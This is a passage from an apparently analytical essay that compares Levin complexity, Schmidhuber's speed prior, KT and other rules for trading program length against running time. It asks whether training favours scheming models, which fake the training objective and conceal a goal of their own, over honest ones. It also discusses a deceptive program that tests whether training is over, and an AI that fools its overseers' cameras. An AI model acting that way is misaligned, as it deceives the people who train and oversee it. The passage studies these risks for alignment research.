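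The lengths could differ if the network stored its concepts in something like a numbered list. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the training goal is at position 12,634 and some goals that would motivate scheming are among the first 100. Writing 12,634 in binary takes 14 digits, and any number up to 100 takes at most seven. The strategic program then saves at least seven bits, so its break-even ratio is at least 128. This is well below $10^{15}$ but still far more than the ten steps require.

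If every label has the same length, the saving is zero. Fixed 50-bit labels would cover all $2^{50}$ concepts, and a pointer to the simplest goal would be as long as a pointer to honesty. Even at Levin's rate, the scheming program's extra running time would then give the honest program an advantage of 0.0014 bits, or odds of 1.001 to 1.

The number of concepts is also generous, since a quadrillion would mean more than a thousand for every parameter in the model. Carlsmith says that the precise number doesn't matter much. That is true of his percentages, but at Levin's rate the number determines how much slower the strategic program can be before the slowdown cancels its savings in length. Labels for $n$ concepts take about $\log_2 n$ bits, so saving one full label offsets a slowdown by a factor of $n$. With his first estimate of 10,000 concepts, the label takes about 13 bits and the break-even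 ratio falls to 10,000.

Hubinger gives a reason to expect a larger saving. He argues that a pointer to the training goal is hard to get exactly right, and illustrates this with a duckling that learns to follow the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but may be a person if humans raised the duckling. A model might likewise learn to do whatever a particular person says, or whatever a particular computer records, and training that distinguishes these from the intended goal would penalise every pointer that is slightly wrong. A correct pointer might need much more detail than an average label. But the strategic model may need the same detail in its world model to act as though it had the training goal.

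The honest goal might also be simple. Carlsmith cites a suggestion by Hubinger and others that predicting the next token is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term ones, in which case scheming saves almost no program length. A network may also more easily adopt goals that come up constantly in training, and the task and the reward come up most often.

If training favoured short goals as strongly as Levin's measure does, and the simplest long-term goal for a given world model happened to be "maximise hydrogen", training should produce schemers with that goal, even if all of the training was about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. The usual stories about scheming involve goals with some link to training, such as a model that learned to collect gold coins and now has the goal of getting gold for all time. These stories assume that training selects goals for more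 than their length.

### Differences too small for training to notice

Carlsmith also warns that both effects could be too small to matter. Training would have to optimise very hard to respond to 0.1% of the compute, let alone 0.0001% of the parameters. How much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning, or how early they stop training, could easily matter more. If so, simplicity and speed are weak evidence about whether training produces a schemer, and the answer depends mostly on one's prior beliefs.

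*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that the extra time that scheming takes doesn't matter for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It proposes a test in which such a model starts with a habit of scheming briefly at the top of its written reasoning, then is trained about as much as R1-Zero was, with a mild penalty for length. The post gives a 75% chance that the habit would survive. It attributes the lack of visible scheming in R1's ordinary training mainly to the human text that the model first learned from, so it doesn't treat that absence as evidence that training selects against slow programs.

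If training halves a program's probability for each extra bit, noise could easily hide the time penalty but not the length saving. At Levin's rate, the time penalty is 0.0014 bits, which changes the odds by a tenth of a percent, while a 50-bit saving changes them by a factor of a quadrillion. Carlsmith's suspicion that the saving would go unnoticed is therefore also a reason to doubt that training rewards shorter programs at anything like Levin's rate.

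## Storing a fact or working it out each time

The strategic program is shorter than the honest one because it works out what training rewards on every run instead of storing it. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post from April 2022, extends this to any useful fact, comparing the complexity added by storing the fact with the complexity added by the running time needed to find it again.

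### What each program pays for

The post compares three programs by listing their parts. All three contain the same search routine and general knowledge, so those lengths cancel.

| Program | Length beyond the shared parts | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | The training objective | Load the objective; plan for the task |
| Simple deceptive | The simplest possible goal; code that joins the training environment to the outside world | Join the two environments; work out the training objective; plan for the task; plan for the outside world |
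| Fast deceptive | The training objective; the simplest possible goal; a test for whether training is over | Run the test; load the objective; plan for the task |

The fast deceptive program loses at any exchange rate, which leaves the honest program and the simple deceptive one. Write $c$ for the length of a part, $t$ for its running time, and $g$ for the function that converts a length into the running time that costs the same. The simple deceptive program can win only if

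$$t(\text{working out the objective}) < g(c(\text{stored objective}))$$

The post reverses this inequality, but its definitions require the direction given here, because the deceptive program gains when working out the objective takes little computation. The inequality also omits several terms that the post says all favour the honest program, so satisfying it is necessary but not sufficient for the deceptive program to be favoured.

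A footnote in the post concedes that $g$ probably doesn't add up neatly across parts. At Levin's rate it doesn't come close. If the honest program takes $T$ steps, $k$ bits pay for extra running time of

$$g(k) = (2^k - 1)\,T$$

Ten bits pay for 1,023 extra runs' worth of time, but twenty bits pay for about a million, not 2,046.

### The case for storing

According to the post, storing a fact should give a lower combined total of program length and running time than working it out each time, at "most reasonable values" of the exchange rate. The post describes search as a way to make a program shorter by letting it run longer. The alternative is a table with an answer for every possible input, which is fast to use but enormous.

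Most programs fall somewhere in between. A chess program might use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations before picking a move. Adding a network that suggests promising moves lets the program explore far fewer continuations, but the network makes the program longer and takes a lot of computation to train. The post concludes that there is a limit to how efficiently a learned search can replace stored knowledge.

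The post favours storage mainly because anyone who searches for a fact must also consider wrong candidates. It describes this intuition as vague and invites other views.

At Levin's rate, testing a few wrong candidates adds very little to a program's complexity. Suppose that testing one candidate takes as long as the program's ordinary run. Testing eight then makes the program take nine times as long, which adds $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. Storing the fact gives a lower total only if the fact takes up no more than about three bits plus the length of the search code.

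### Blind search breaks even

The post's intuition does better when the program has no clue where to look. A $k$-bit fact is one of $2^k$ possible strings, and a blind search may have to try them all. Let the search code take $s$ bits and each test take $\tau$ steps. Replacing the stored fact with a search then changes the program's Kt-cost by

$$s - k + \log_2\!\left(1 + 2^k\,\frac{\tau}{T}\right) \approx s + \log_2 \frac{\tau}{T}$$

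The length of the fact has dropped out. Storing $k$ bits costs $k$ bits, and searching blindly for them costs about $k$ doublings of the running time, which Levin's rate prices at $k$ bits. Only the search code and the cost of each test remain. If a test takes as long as the ordinary run, the search loses by the length of its code. If a test takes a thousandth of that time, the search gets 10 bits back. (Stopping at the right answer halves the average number of tries, which is worth one more bit.)

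*Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) labels Levin complexity "Time = Information". It estimates that the universe has performed $10^{123}$ computational steps since the Big Bang, and concludes that a deterministic system would have produced about 400 bits of information in that time. A blind search for a 500-bit fact could therefore never finish, although Levin's measure would score it about the same as a program that stored the fact. Training can't select a program that never finishes, so the equal scores don't make search a practical alternative to storage for long facts.

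### A search with some guidance

Take a 40-bit fact, 15 bits of search code, and tests that each take as long as the ordinary run.

| How the program gets the fact | Bits of length | Bits for extra running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores it | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Tries all $2^{40}$ candidates | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Tries $2^{25}$ candidates | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Tries $2^{10}$ candidates | 15 | 10 | 25 |

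Trying every candidate scores 15 bits worse than storing the answer. A search that needs only 1,024 tests scores about 15 bits better than storing it, although it makes the program a thousand times slower. The two methods tie at $2^{25}$ tests, or about 34 million, so a search matches storage if it rules out all but one candidate in 32,768 before testing.

Fifteen bits is less than two characters of text. A figure that small makes sense only because both programs already contain a general search routine, so the extra code can call it. The code must also include a way to recognise the right answer. For a training objective, this requires evidence about what the trainers reward. Describing that evidence could use up the saving if it isn't already in the program's general knowledge or input.

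A program can also check some facts in parts. A combination lock that clicks at each correct digit is much easier to open than one that clicks only at the last. If the program can test the first 20 bits of the fact before it looks for the other 20, it needs at most $2 \times 2^{20} = 2^{21}$ tests. With no guidance beyond this partial check, the search totals 15 + 21 = 36 bits, 4 fewer than storing the fact.

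The effect grows with the number of facts. Storing ten separate 40-bit facts takes 400 bits. Searching blindly for them one after another takes $10 \times 2^{40}$ tests, which adds 43.3 bits, for a total of 58.3 with the search code. The total stays small because ten searches take only ten times as long as one, which adds only 3.3 bits at Levin's rate. Searching for an objective with many parts is therefore better than storing it at this rate, provided the program can check each part separately. If it can only check the whole objective, it has to search for all 400 bits at once, and the advantage disappears.

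### Evidence from chess engines

The post uses chess as a real example of the exchange rate between knowledge and search. Programmers keep adding better heuristics to chess engines, so an older engine needs much more computation to match a newer one. The post cites a graph from *Measuring hardware overhang*, which ran the modern engine Stockfish 8 at lower and lower speeds. Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's level with only as much computation as a 1994 desktop computer could provide. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Overall, better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

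*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* made a more direct comparison and found that Stockfish 3 needs 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, released about eight years later. According to the post, such results suggest how much stored heuristics are worth, since only an exponential increase in computation can offset a few years of programmers' work.

But Levin complexity takes the logarithm of that exponential, so 32 times the computation adds only 5 bits, and 1,000 times adds about 10. One character of source code usually takes 8 bits. If equal strength counts as equal output, Stockfish 3 with 32 times the computation has a better Levin score than the newer version, unless eight years of improvements lengthened the program by five bits or less.

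The contrast is even larger for endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with few pieces left on the board. The tables for up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes, or about $10^{15}$ bits. *Benchmarking an old chess engine* puts their value at about 50 points of Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 at high speed loses 62 points when its computation is cut to an eighth, so roughly three doublings of computation could replace the tables. A short program could also rebuild them from the rules of chess. Even if that took $10^{24}$ steps, the running time would add at most 80 bits to a program's Kt-cost.

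Results from neural networks are similar. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves and then play without search. Their network with 9 million parameters had a tournament rating of 2,025, and the one with 270 million reached 2,299, so 261 million more parameters added 274 points. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's move-choosing network was rated 1,777 alone and 2,470 with 400 simulations per move. The simulations added 693 points and multiplied the running time by about 400, which is equivalent to 8.6 bits of program length at Levin's rate.

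Parameter count is only a rough measure of description length, and Ruoss and colleagues caution against comparing engines that learned in different ways. But even at one bit per parameter, the gap between 8.6 bits and 261 million is too wide for these problems to close. Their largest network played at grandmaster level against humans on novel positions, so it had learned much more than a table of answers. It was still weaker than the engine whose search it was imitating.

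The benefit of doubling search also varies. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a network of 6.3 million parameters that was rated 1,658 without search and 2,456 with 100 searches per move. Going from 1,000 searches to 100,000, also a factor of 100, raised the rating only from 2,925 to 3,251. At Levin's rate, each of these steps is equivalent to 6.6 bits of program length.

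Chess engine developers store heuristics because their programs play against a clock and storage is plentiful. The chess evidence therefore supports the post's intuition when running time is weighted as heavily as it is for those developers, which is far more heavily than in Levin's measure.

### Remembering the answer

A program that works out a fact instead of storing it spends time doing so on every run. The post warns that this changes if a network has memory outside its weights that persists between training episodes, because the program could then do its strategic reasoning once and reuse the result. The post suggests treating the whole of training as one long episode in that case. According to the post, it is plausible that no effective penalty on running time would then remain.

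In the 40-bit example, suppose the program runs for a million episodes and makes its $2^{10}$ tests only once. The search then adds

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2^{10}}{10^{6}}\right) \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits}$$

instead of 10. Even trying all $2^{40}$ candidates adds only 20.1 bits when a million episodes share the work. With the search code, that makes 35.1 bits, so blind search now beats storing the fact by about 5.

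A commenter replied that a time penalty still makes sense in one long episode if it applies to thinking time per chess move or per predicted word. Such a penalty would stop the program from doing the whole search at once. But a program with memory could spread the 1,024 tests over the million episodes, which would lengthen each episode by a tenth of a percent and again add a penalty of 0.0015 bits.

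A stronger reply is that a remembered conclusion also takes up storage. Levin's measure counts the bits of the program but not the bits it writes down while running. If the score added one bit for each remembered bit, it would include 15 bits for the search code and 40 for the answer, which is 15 more than storing the answer directly. The same happens if training writes the conclusion into the network's weights. The strategic program then contains the training objective as well as a goal of its own, so it is longer than the honest program.

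Whether remembering a conclusion adds to program length therefore depends on where it is stored. Notes that an AI agent keeps in a file between tasks don't add to the length of its network, so the post recommends avoiding memory across episodes.

### Searching for a better search

Training is a search, and it may produce a program that also searches. That program could look for a faster search program, and so on. The post raises the possibility that with each new level, facts would take less computation to re-derive, so the exchange rate between length and time would never settle.

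The post gives several reasons for doubt. If an inner search can find a much better method, the outer search could probably have found it with a little more effort. The outer search would also have to notice, within a single episode, that the inner one was better and switch to it. The post's author would also have expected to see something like this in nature or human development, but couldn't think of an example. If the nesting stops after some number of levels, a fixed exchange rate returns, although time would count for less relative to length than before.

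Levin's rate gives a further reason, because at every level, finding bits by blind search adds as much to the total as storing them. In the example, storing the 15-bit search code and making $2^{10}$ tests comes to 25 bits. A program that searches blindly for the search code has to try up to $2^{15}$ versions and give each one $2^{10}$ tests. That is $2^{25}$ tests, which also counts as 25 bits, and the outer search needs some code as well. The extra level lowers the total only if the program has some information about which search methods work, or can use the method it finds for many different facts.

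### Can a program's goal be separated from its search?

All these comparisons assume that the honest and strategic programs share a search routine and differ in the goal they give it. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to train a network towards general abilities that have "goals factored out". The author answered that the programs are simplifications and that a network trained by gradient descent would look nothing like them. In the author's view, the argument requires only that any optimiser take up some minimum amount of space, whatever its goal. The commenter replied that which models apply depends greatly on what such a network looks like.

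The author also held that replacing the search routine with many heuristics would strengthen the case against deception, because it would multiply both length and running time. At Levin's rate, multiplying both has the opposite effect. Suppose the strategic program is 25 bits shorter, and heuristics make both programs 100 times longer and 100 times slower. The strategic program is then 2,500 bits shorter, while the ratio of the running times stays the same. The claim could still be right if the heuristics are specific to a goal, since a strategic program might then need one set for its own goal and another for the task.

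A different commenter argued that a competent program would need almost no extra time to work out the training objective, because doing the task well already involves most of the same reasoning. The author replied that an honest program could then also avoid storing the objective, and instead have the goal of finding out what the environment rewards and doing it. For example, a customer-service chatbot could infer that people want cordial service and provide it, whereas a program whose goal is to make paperclips would reach the same behaviour only after reasoning about its long-term plans.

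This reply removes the 40-bit saving in the example, because neither program now stores the fact. It also settles the case of the commenter's proposed hybrid, which stores a test for deployment and works out the objective during training. Removing the test and the hidden goal from the hybrid would leave an honest program that is both shorter and faster. The commenter conceded that the hybrid must be "either slower or more complex".

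The reply is less decisive against the simple deceptive program because, as the commenter pointed out, "I want X" can be shorter than "I want to figure out what the environment wants". The deceptive program could then still be a few bits shorter, which at Levin's rate is enough to offset a large slowdown.

An honest program of this kind can still be unsafe. One commenter described an AI that guards diamonds, learns that its trainers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras when it can. The author agreed that the argument doesn't cover this case, because such an AI has no secret objective and is pursuing what training rewarded.

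## Other ways to price runtime, applied to the same case

Levin's rate is one of many ways to weigh running time against program length. This section compares it with others on a single case, using the smaller of Carlsmith's two estimates. The strategic program is 50 bits shorter than the honest one and takes 10,000 steps on each input, where the honest program takes 9,990. The two behave identically in training. A rule that combines length and running time assigns the ten extra steps a penalty in bits, and the strategic program scores better if that penalty is below 50.

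Levin's price is 0.0014 bits. The best-known alternative charges half as much, and others charge thousands or even billions of times more.

### A different weight on the logarithm

The smallest change to Levin's rule keeps the logarithm and multiplies it by a time coefficient, giving the score $|p| + \alpha \log_2 t(p)$. A doubling of the running time then costs $\alpha$ bits, so a program that is $k$ bits shorter has the better score when

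$$\frac{t(a)}{t(b)} < 2^{k/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, fifty bits of program length offset 25 doublings of the running time instead of 50. The break-even ratio falls from a quadrillion to $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, and the ten extra steps add 0.0029 bits. For the honest program to have the lower total, $\alpha$ would have to exceed $50 / 0.00144$, or about 34,600. Each doubling of the running time would then count as much as adding more than four kilobytes to the program.

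At the other end, $\alpha = 0$ gives Solomonoff's rule, which counts only length and allows any slowdown at all.

Rounding can also remove the effect of the ten steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) rounds the logarithm in Levin's measure up to a whole number. The logarithms of 9,990 and 10,000 are 13.286 and 13.288. Both round up to 14, so the strategic program keeps its full 50-bit lead.

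### Schmidhuber's speed prior charges twice for length

The two best-known speed priors both come from Levin's search, but they have different exchange rates. The prior $S_{Kt}$ gives each program a weight of $2^{-|p|}/t$, which matches Levin's rate. The older one is Schmidhuber's, which he defined in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and made the subject of *The Speed Prior* (2002). His definition uses the phases of the search, in which program $p$ gets $2^{i-|p|}$ steps in phase $i$:

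$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $p \to_i x$ means that $p$ prints a string beginning with $x$ during phase $i$. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gives it half the previous phase's weight. Within a phase, each program that prints such a string gets the coin-tossing weight $2^{-|p|}$.

Length therefore enters twice. A program first finishes in phase $|p| + \log_2 t$, rounded up, so the weight of that phase is already about $2^{-|p|}/t$. Multiplying by the program's own weight gives

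$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t} \times 2^{-|p|} = \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t}$$

The program also finishes in every later phase, but those contributions only double the total. Filan and colleagues prove that Schmidhuber's prior equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of these weights over all programs that print $x$.

If one program is $k$ bits shorter than another and takes $r$ times as long, its odds under this prior are

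$$\frac{2^{2k}}{r} = \frac{4^k}{r}$$

The break-even ratio is therefore $4^k$, compared with $2^k$ for Levin's measure. (Rounding to whole phases can change the $4^k$ figure by up to a factor of two.) Saving one bit of length offsets two doublings of the running time, and saving fifty bits offsets a slowdown of $4^{50}$, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. In the notation used above, $\alpha = 1/2$. Despite its name, Schmidhuber's speed prior allows a greater slowdown per bit saved than Levin's measure does.

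Schmidhuber also gives a procedure, GUESS, that samples outputs from his prior and makes the double charge easier to see. It first tosses a coin until heads comes up. If that takes $i$ tosses, the program starts with an allowance of $2^i$ steps. GUESS generates the program as it runs. Whenever the machine needs the next bit, GUESS chooses it with another toss and halves the allowance.

Each extra bit of program therefore cuts the program's probability to a quarter. The toss has only a 50% chance of producing the right bit. The extra bit also halves the allowance, so the opening run of tosses must be one toss longer, which is half as likely.

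In the earlier search example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps ties under Levin's measure with a 10-bit program that needs 1,024,000. In GUESS, both need an opening run of at least 30 tosses to have enough time left after the halvings. But later tosses must then match 20 bits for the first program and only 10 for the second, so the second is 1,024 times as likely.

Schmidhuber halves the allowance so that the two possible continuations of a program get equal time. His postulate about slow computations doesn't determine the exchange rate, because $S_{Kt}$ also keeps the total probability of strings that take more than $t$ steps to at most $1/t$. A bound of this kind is therefore compatible with both $2^k$ and $4^k$.

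### A fixed price for every step

A linear time penalty drops the logarithm and scores a program as $|p| + \lambda t(p)$, where $\lambda$ is a price in bits per step. Ten extra steps cost $10\lambda$ bits, so the strategic program wins only if

$$10\lambda < 50 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda < 5 \text{ bits per step}$$

If each step counts as one bit, shortening a program by fifty bits offsets fifty more steps, a slowdown of half a percent for a program that takes 10,000 steps. Levin's measure adds about 0.00014 bits for one more step at that running time.

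As a prior, a linear penalty multiplies a program's weight by $2^{-\lambda}$ for every step, as if the machine had the same chance of breaking down at each one. With $\lambda = 5$, the machine would complete a given step only one time in 32, which is an odd assumption about a machine that runs programs of 10,000 steps. A developer could still impose the penalty without making that assumption. It would favour storage over computation everywhere, since a stored answer of up to 49 bits would beat a ten-step calculation even if the calculation's code took no space.

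*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests penalties that developers could add to the training loss, such as one on the average number of activations the network uses per task. It also notes that speed priors "come in families with corresponding tunable parameters". One parameter is how heavily to penalise running time, and another is whether to penalise the average number of steps across inputs or the maximum.

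The post reports Paul Colognese's argument that penalizing the maximum running time leaves plenty of room for deception on easy inputs. Suppose the honest program takes 5,000 steps on half its inputs and 9,990 on the rest. A strategic program could spend up to 4,990 extra steps on every easy input without raising the maximum. Using all of them would raise the average by 2,495 steps, which would increase the penalty if it were based on the average.

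Ranking programs by time alone doesn't give a prior because, as the post points out, neither average nor maximum step counts yield a proper probability distribution without some term for simplicity. Infinitely many programs can take the same number of steps, for instance because they differ only in code that never runs, and infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to one.

Some programmers take the logarithm of length instead of time, the reverse of Levin's choice. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) scores programs that label events in simulations, such as one ball curving around another. Its length penalty is a fifth of the natural logarithm of the number of lines, and stops growing at 1,000 lines. Its time penalty is zero up to the average running time of the existing programs, then rises linearly to 1 at twice that average. Halving a program's length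 therefore lowers the length penalty by about 0.14, which offsets the penalty for extra running time equal to 14% of the average.

Both programs in the fixed case would far exceed the 1,000-line cap, so the 50-bit saving would make no difference. If the average were 9,990 steps, the ten extra steps would add a penalty of 0.001, and the honest program would win.

### KT adds the time itself

KT complexity is a standard measure in complexity theory that counts running time linearly. *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005) defines a string's KT complexity as the smallest possible sum of a program's length and its running time, with no logarithm. The paper uses a capital T because time gets "exponentially more weight" than in Levin's Kt.

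KT also counts time differently. Levin's original measure counts the steps a program takes to print the whole string, while KT counts the steps the program needs to determine a single bit on request, using the slowest bit. If the string lists a program's yes-or-no answers to all possible inputs, KT counts the time for the slowest single answer. That makes it a reasonable fit for a network that handles one input at a time.

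In the fixed case, KT adds ten bits for the ten extra steps, so the strategic program still wins by 40 bits. It loses if scheming takes more than fifty extra steps. The earlier estimate was that strategic reasoning might use ten whole layers of a 120-layer network, which is 900 steps at 90 steps per layer. The honest program would then win by 850 bits under KT. Under Levin's measure, the same layers add only 0.13 bits, so the strategic program would still win.

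### A hard limit

Another option is to set a time limit in advance and choose the shortest program that meets it. Complexity theorists write the resulting measure as $K^t$, with the limit as a superscript, which makes it easy to confuse with Kt and KT. Running time within the limit doesn't affect the measure, and a program that exceeds the limit doesn't qualify, however short it is.

With a limit of 10,000 steps or more, the strategic program wins because it is 50 bits shorter. With a limit between 9,990 and 9,999, only the honest program finishes in time, and below 9,990 neither does.

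A limit on running time makes sense when the question already includes one, because we then don't need to choose an exchange rate between running time and program length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), for example, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. It considers only programs that run within the observer's budget and looks for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it leaves unexplained.

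In other settings the limit can be awkward, because the result can depend heavily on the choice of universal machine. Allender and colleagues point out that switching machines might change $K^t$ enormously, whereas it changes Kt by only a logarithmic amount. Suppose the limit is 10,000 steps and a second machine takes 0.05% longer to run any program. The strategic program now takes 10,005 steps and no longer qualifies, while the other takes 9,995 and still does. The ratio of their running times is unchanged, so the difference between their Levin scores is too.

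Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, consider every time limit at once by studying the curve that gives the length of the shortest program that meets each limit. For the two programs here, the curve starts at 9,990 steps and drops by 50 bits at 10,000. Both programs lie on the curve, so it doesn't rank them. Levin's measure selects the point that minimizes length plus the logarithm of the limit, and a linear penalty selects the point that minimizes length plus $\lambda$ times the limit.

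### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the penalty each rule assigns to the ten extra steps. The last row shows the percent-for-percent comparison implicit in Carlsmith's argument, applied to a trillion-bit program.

| Rule | Score (lower is better) | Price of ten extra steps | Slowdown that 50 bits offset | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | $\lvert p\rvert$ | 0 | Any | Strategic, by 50 bits |
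| Schmidhuber's speed prior | $\lvert p\rvert + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 t$ | 0.0007 bits | $4^{50}$, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ times | Strategic, by 49.9993 bits |
| Levin's measure | $\lvert p\rvert + \log_2 t$ | 0.0014 bits | $2^{50}$, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ times | Strategic, by 49.9986 bits |
| Double weight on time ($\alpha = 2$) | $\lvert p\rvert + 2\log_2 t$ | 0.0029 bits | $2^{25}$, about 34 million times | Strategic, by 49.9971 bits |
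| KT | $\lvert p\rvert + t$, for one answer | 10 bits | 50 steps, or 1.005 times | Strategic, by 40 bits |
| Linear time penalty | $\lvert p\rvert + \lambda t$ | $10\lambda$ bits | $50/\lambda$ steps | Strategic if $\lambda < 5$, honest if $\lambda > 5$ |
| Hard limit of $L$ steps | $\lvert p\rvert$, if $t \le L$ | 0 within the limit | Up to $L$ steps in total | Strategic if $L \ge 10{,}000$, honest if $L$ is 9,990 to 9,999 |
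| Percent for percent | $\lvert p\rvert \times t$ | 1 billion bits | 1.00000000005 times | Honest |

The logarithmic rules in the table allow maximum slowdowns ranging from $10^7$ to $10^{30}$, but they all give the same winner because the strategic program's slowdown is only a tenth of a percent. The winner would change only if the penalty exceeded five bits per step, about 35,000 times Levin's rate for a program of this speed. The penalty under the percent-for-percent rule is far higher than that.

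### Ratios and differences

So far the comparison has counted the running time on one input, but a trained model handles many. Suppose it handles a billion, and the strategic program takes its ten extra steps on every one. The strategic program then takes 10 trillion steps in total, and the honest one takes 9.99 trillion.

Levin's measure still adds 0.0014 bits for the extra steps, because this amount depends only on the ratio of the two running times. The amount added also depends only on that ratio for any value of $\alpha$, as do the odds under Schmidhuber's prior.

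A linear penalty depends on the difference between the running times, and that grows with the number of inputs:

$$\lambda \times 10^9 \times (10{,}000 - 9{,}990) = 10^{10}\,\lambda$$

At one bit per step, the strategic program scores 40 bits better if the rule counts steps on one input, and almost 10 billion bits worse if it counts steps on all of them. Counting all the inputs also lowers the break-even price from five bits per step to five billionths of a bit. A linear price therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the period over which it counts steps.

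A linear penalty on the whole run also depends heavily on how often the program reasons about its strategy. If it reasons once and stores the conclusion, the run has only ten extra steps. At one bit per step, these add ten bits to the penalty, and the strategic program is again ahead by 40 bits. At Levin's rate, the reasoning adds almost nothing to the penalty, whether the program does it once or repeatedly.

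Logarithmic rules keep this stability only if they take the logarithm of the total time. If a rule instead took the logarithm for each input and added up the results, the ten extra steps would add $0.0014 \times n$ bits over $n$ similar inputs, which is the same as setting $\alpha = n$. The honest program would have the lower total after about 34,600 inputs, and after a billion its total would be 1.4 million bits lower. Adding up the logarithms no longer gives Levin's measure, but it would be an easy mistake to make when turning the measure into a penalty for each training example.

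Allender and colleagues met the same issue when they defined KT, which counts the time needed to produce one bit of the string at a time. They redefined Kt to count time the same way, and this changed its value by at most the logarithm of the string's length, or about 30 bits for a string of a billion bits. KT could change far more if it counted the time to print the whole string. Printing a billion bits takes at least a billion steps, so even a string of a billion zeros would have a KT value above a billion.

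### What complexity theorists use each measure for

Complexity theorists use Kt, KT and $K^t$ side by side, because each matches a different quantity that they already care about.

Allender and colleagues prove that the KT complexity of a function's table of answers is polynomially related to the size of the smallest circuit for the function, meaning that neither is more than roughly a fixed power of the other. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its size (counted by its connections) is a common measure of how hard a function is to compute. A small circuit has a short description, and a program can evaluate it quickly. Conversely, a short program that answers quickly can be turned into a small circuit with the program's code built in. This conversion would fail if KT took the logarithm of time, because a program with a low score could run for exponentially many steps and need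 an enormous circuit.

Kt matches exponential time for the same reason. At Levin's rate, $m$ bits of score can cover $2^m$ steps. Allender and colleagues show that Kt stays within a constant factor of a version of KT in which the program can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain exponential-time questions in a single step. Counting only the logarithm of the running time therefore gives about the same score as counting the full running time but letting the program use this oracle.

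They also show that recognising strings with high Kt is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, under suitable reductions between problems. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) still relies on this link for its lower bounds. Some exponential-time problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, but Goldberg and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody had proved this for the problem of deciding whether a string's Kt is below a given number.

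The hard limit is useful in cryptography, which depends on one-way functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Lu and Oliveira describe Liu and Pass's result that these functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is hard to estimate for typical strings, where the time limit $t$ is a fixed polynomial in the string's length. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, discusses this result alongside the one about KT and circuits and proposes looking for a common measure behind them.

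To study memory instead of time, Allender and colleagues defined another measure, which adds a program's length to the memory it uses. In each case, a theorem connects the weighting to something outside the measure. For scheming, the corresponding quantity would be how much extra length training allows in return for speed, and none of these theorems is about training.

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) compares language models' predictions with exact ones calculated from 86 million short programs on a tiny machine. It weights programs by length alone when a model has to infer a hidden program from examples of its inputs and outputs, but adds a Levin-style penalty for running time when the evidence arrives one symbol at a time. Every program also has a hard limit of 1,024 steps.

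The runtime penalty here is the number of bits needed to write the running time in a code that marks its own end, so it is slightly higher than Levin's. A time of 1,024 steps takes 17 bits in this code, compared with 10 under Levin's formula. Without the hard limit, 9,990 and 10,000 steps would take 20 bits each, so the strategic program's ten extra steps would again add no bits.

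## Whether any price selects the honest program

Levin's measure favours the strategic program because it gives so little weight to running time. Someone who could choose how training weighs length against speed might keep raising the time coefficient $\alpha$ until training no longer favours strategic programs.

But other programs fit the training data too. One is a lookup table that stores the correct answer to every training input. It is very long but very fast, so if the price of running time rises far enough, it beats the honest program as well.

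### What a very high price buys

A table of the squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 gives the square of 37 at once but has no entry for 1,001. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger warns that a strong enough bias towards speed leads to this kind of memorisation. A milder form is to write out a loop in full. If training never needed more than ten rounds of a calculation, a program with ten copies of the code saves the time of checking whether to repeat it, but fails on any input that needs more than ten rounds.

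The post's main example is a simulation of perfect spheres bouncing in a cube. During training, most spheres collide only with close neighbours. The shortest program handles a collision between any two spheres, since restricting it to neighbours would take extra code. Penalising running time favours the restricted program, which skips distant pairs. That program works well in training but fails once the spheres start to mix.

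As an invented example, take 1,000 spheres, which form 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has ten neighbours, only 5,000 pairs matter in training. Listing them takes 100,000 bits, since each pair names two spheres at 10 bits each. If running time is proportional to the number of pairs checked, the list makes the program about 100 times faster, or 6.64 doublings. The program with the list therefore scores better than the general program once $\alpha$ exceeds $100{,}000 / 6.64$, about 15,000. At Levin's rate of $\alpha = 1$, the general program scores better by more than 99,990 bits.

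In Hubinger's post, which is written as a dialogue, the reply is that better data could prevent much of this. If the training examples include enough mixing, a program that ignores distant pairs makes mistakes and is ruled out, however running time is weighted.

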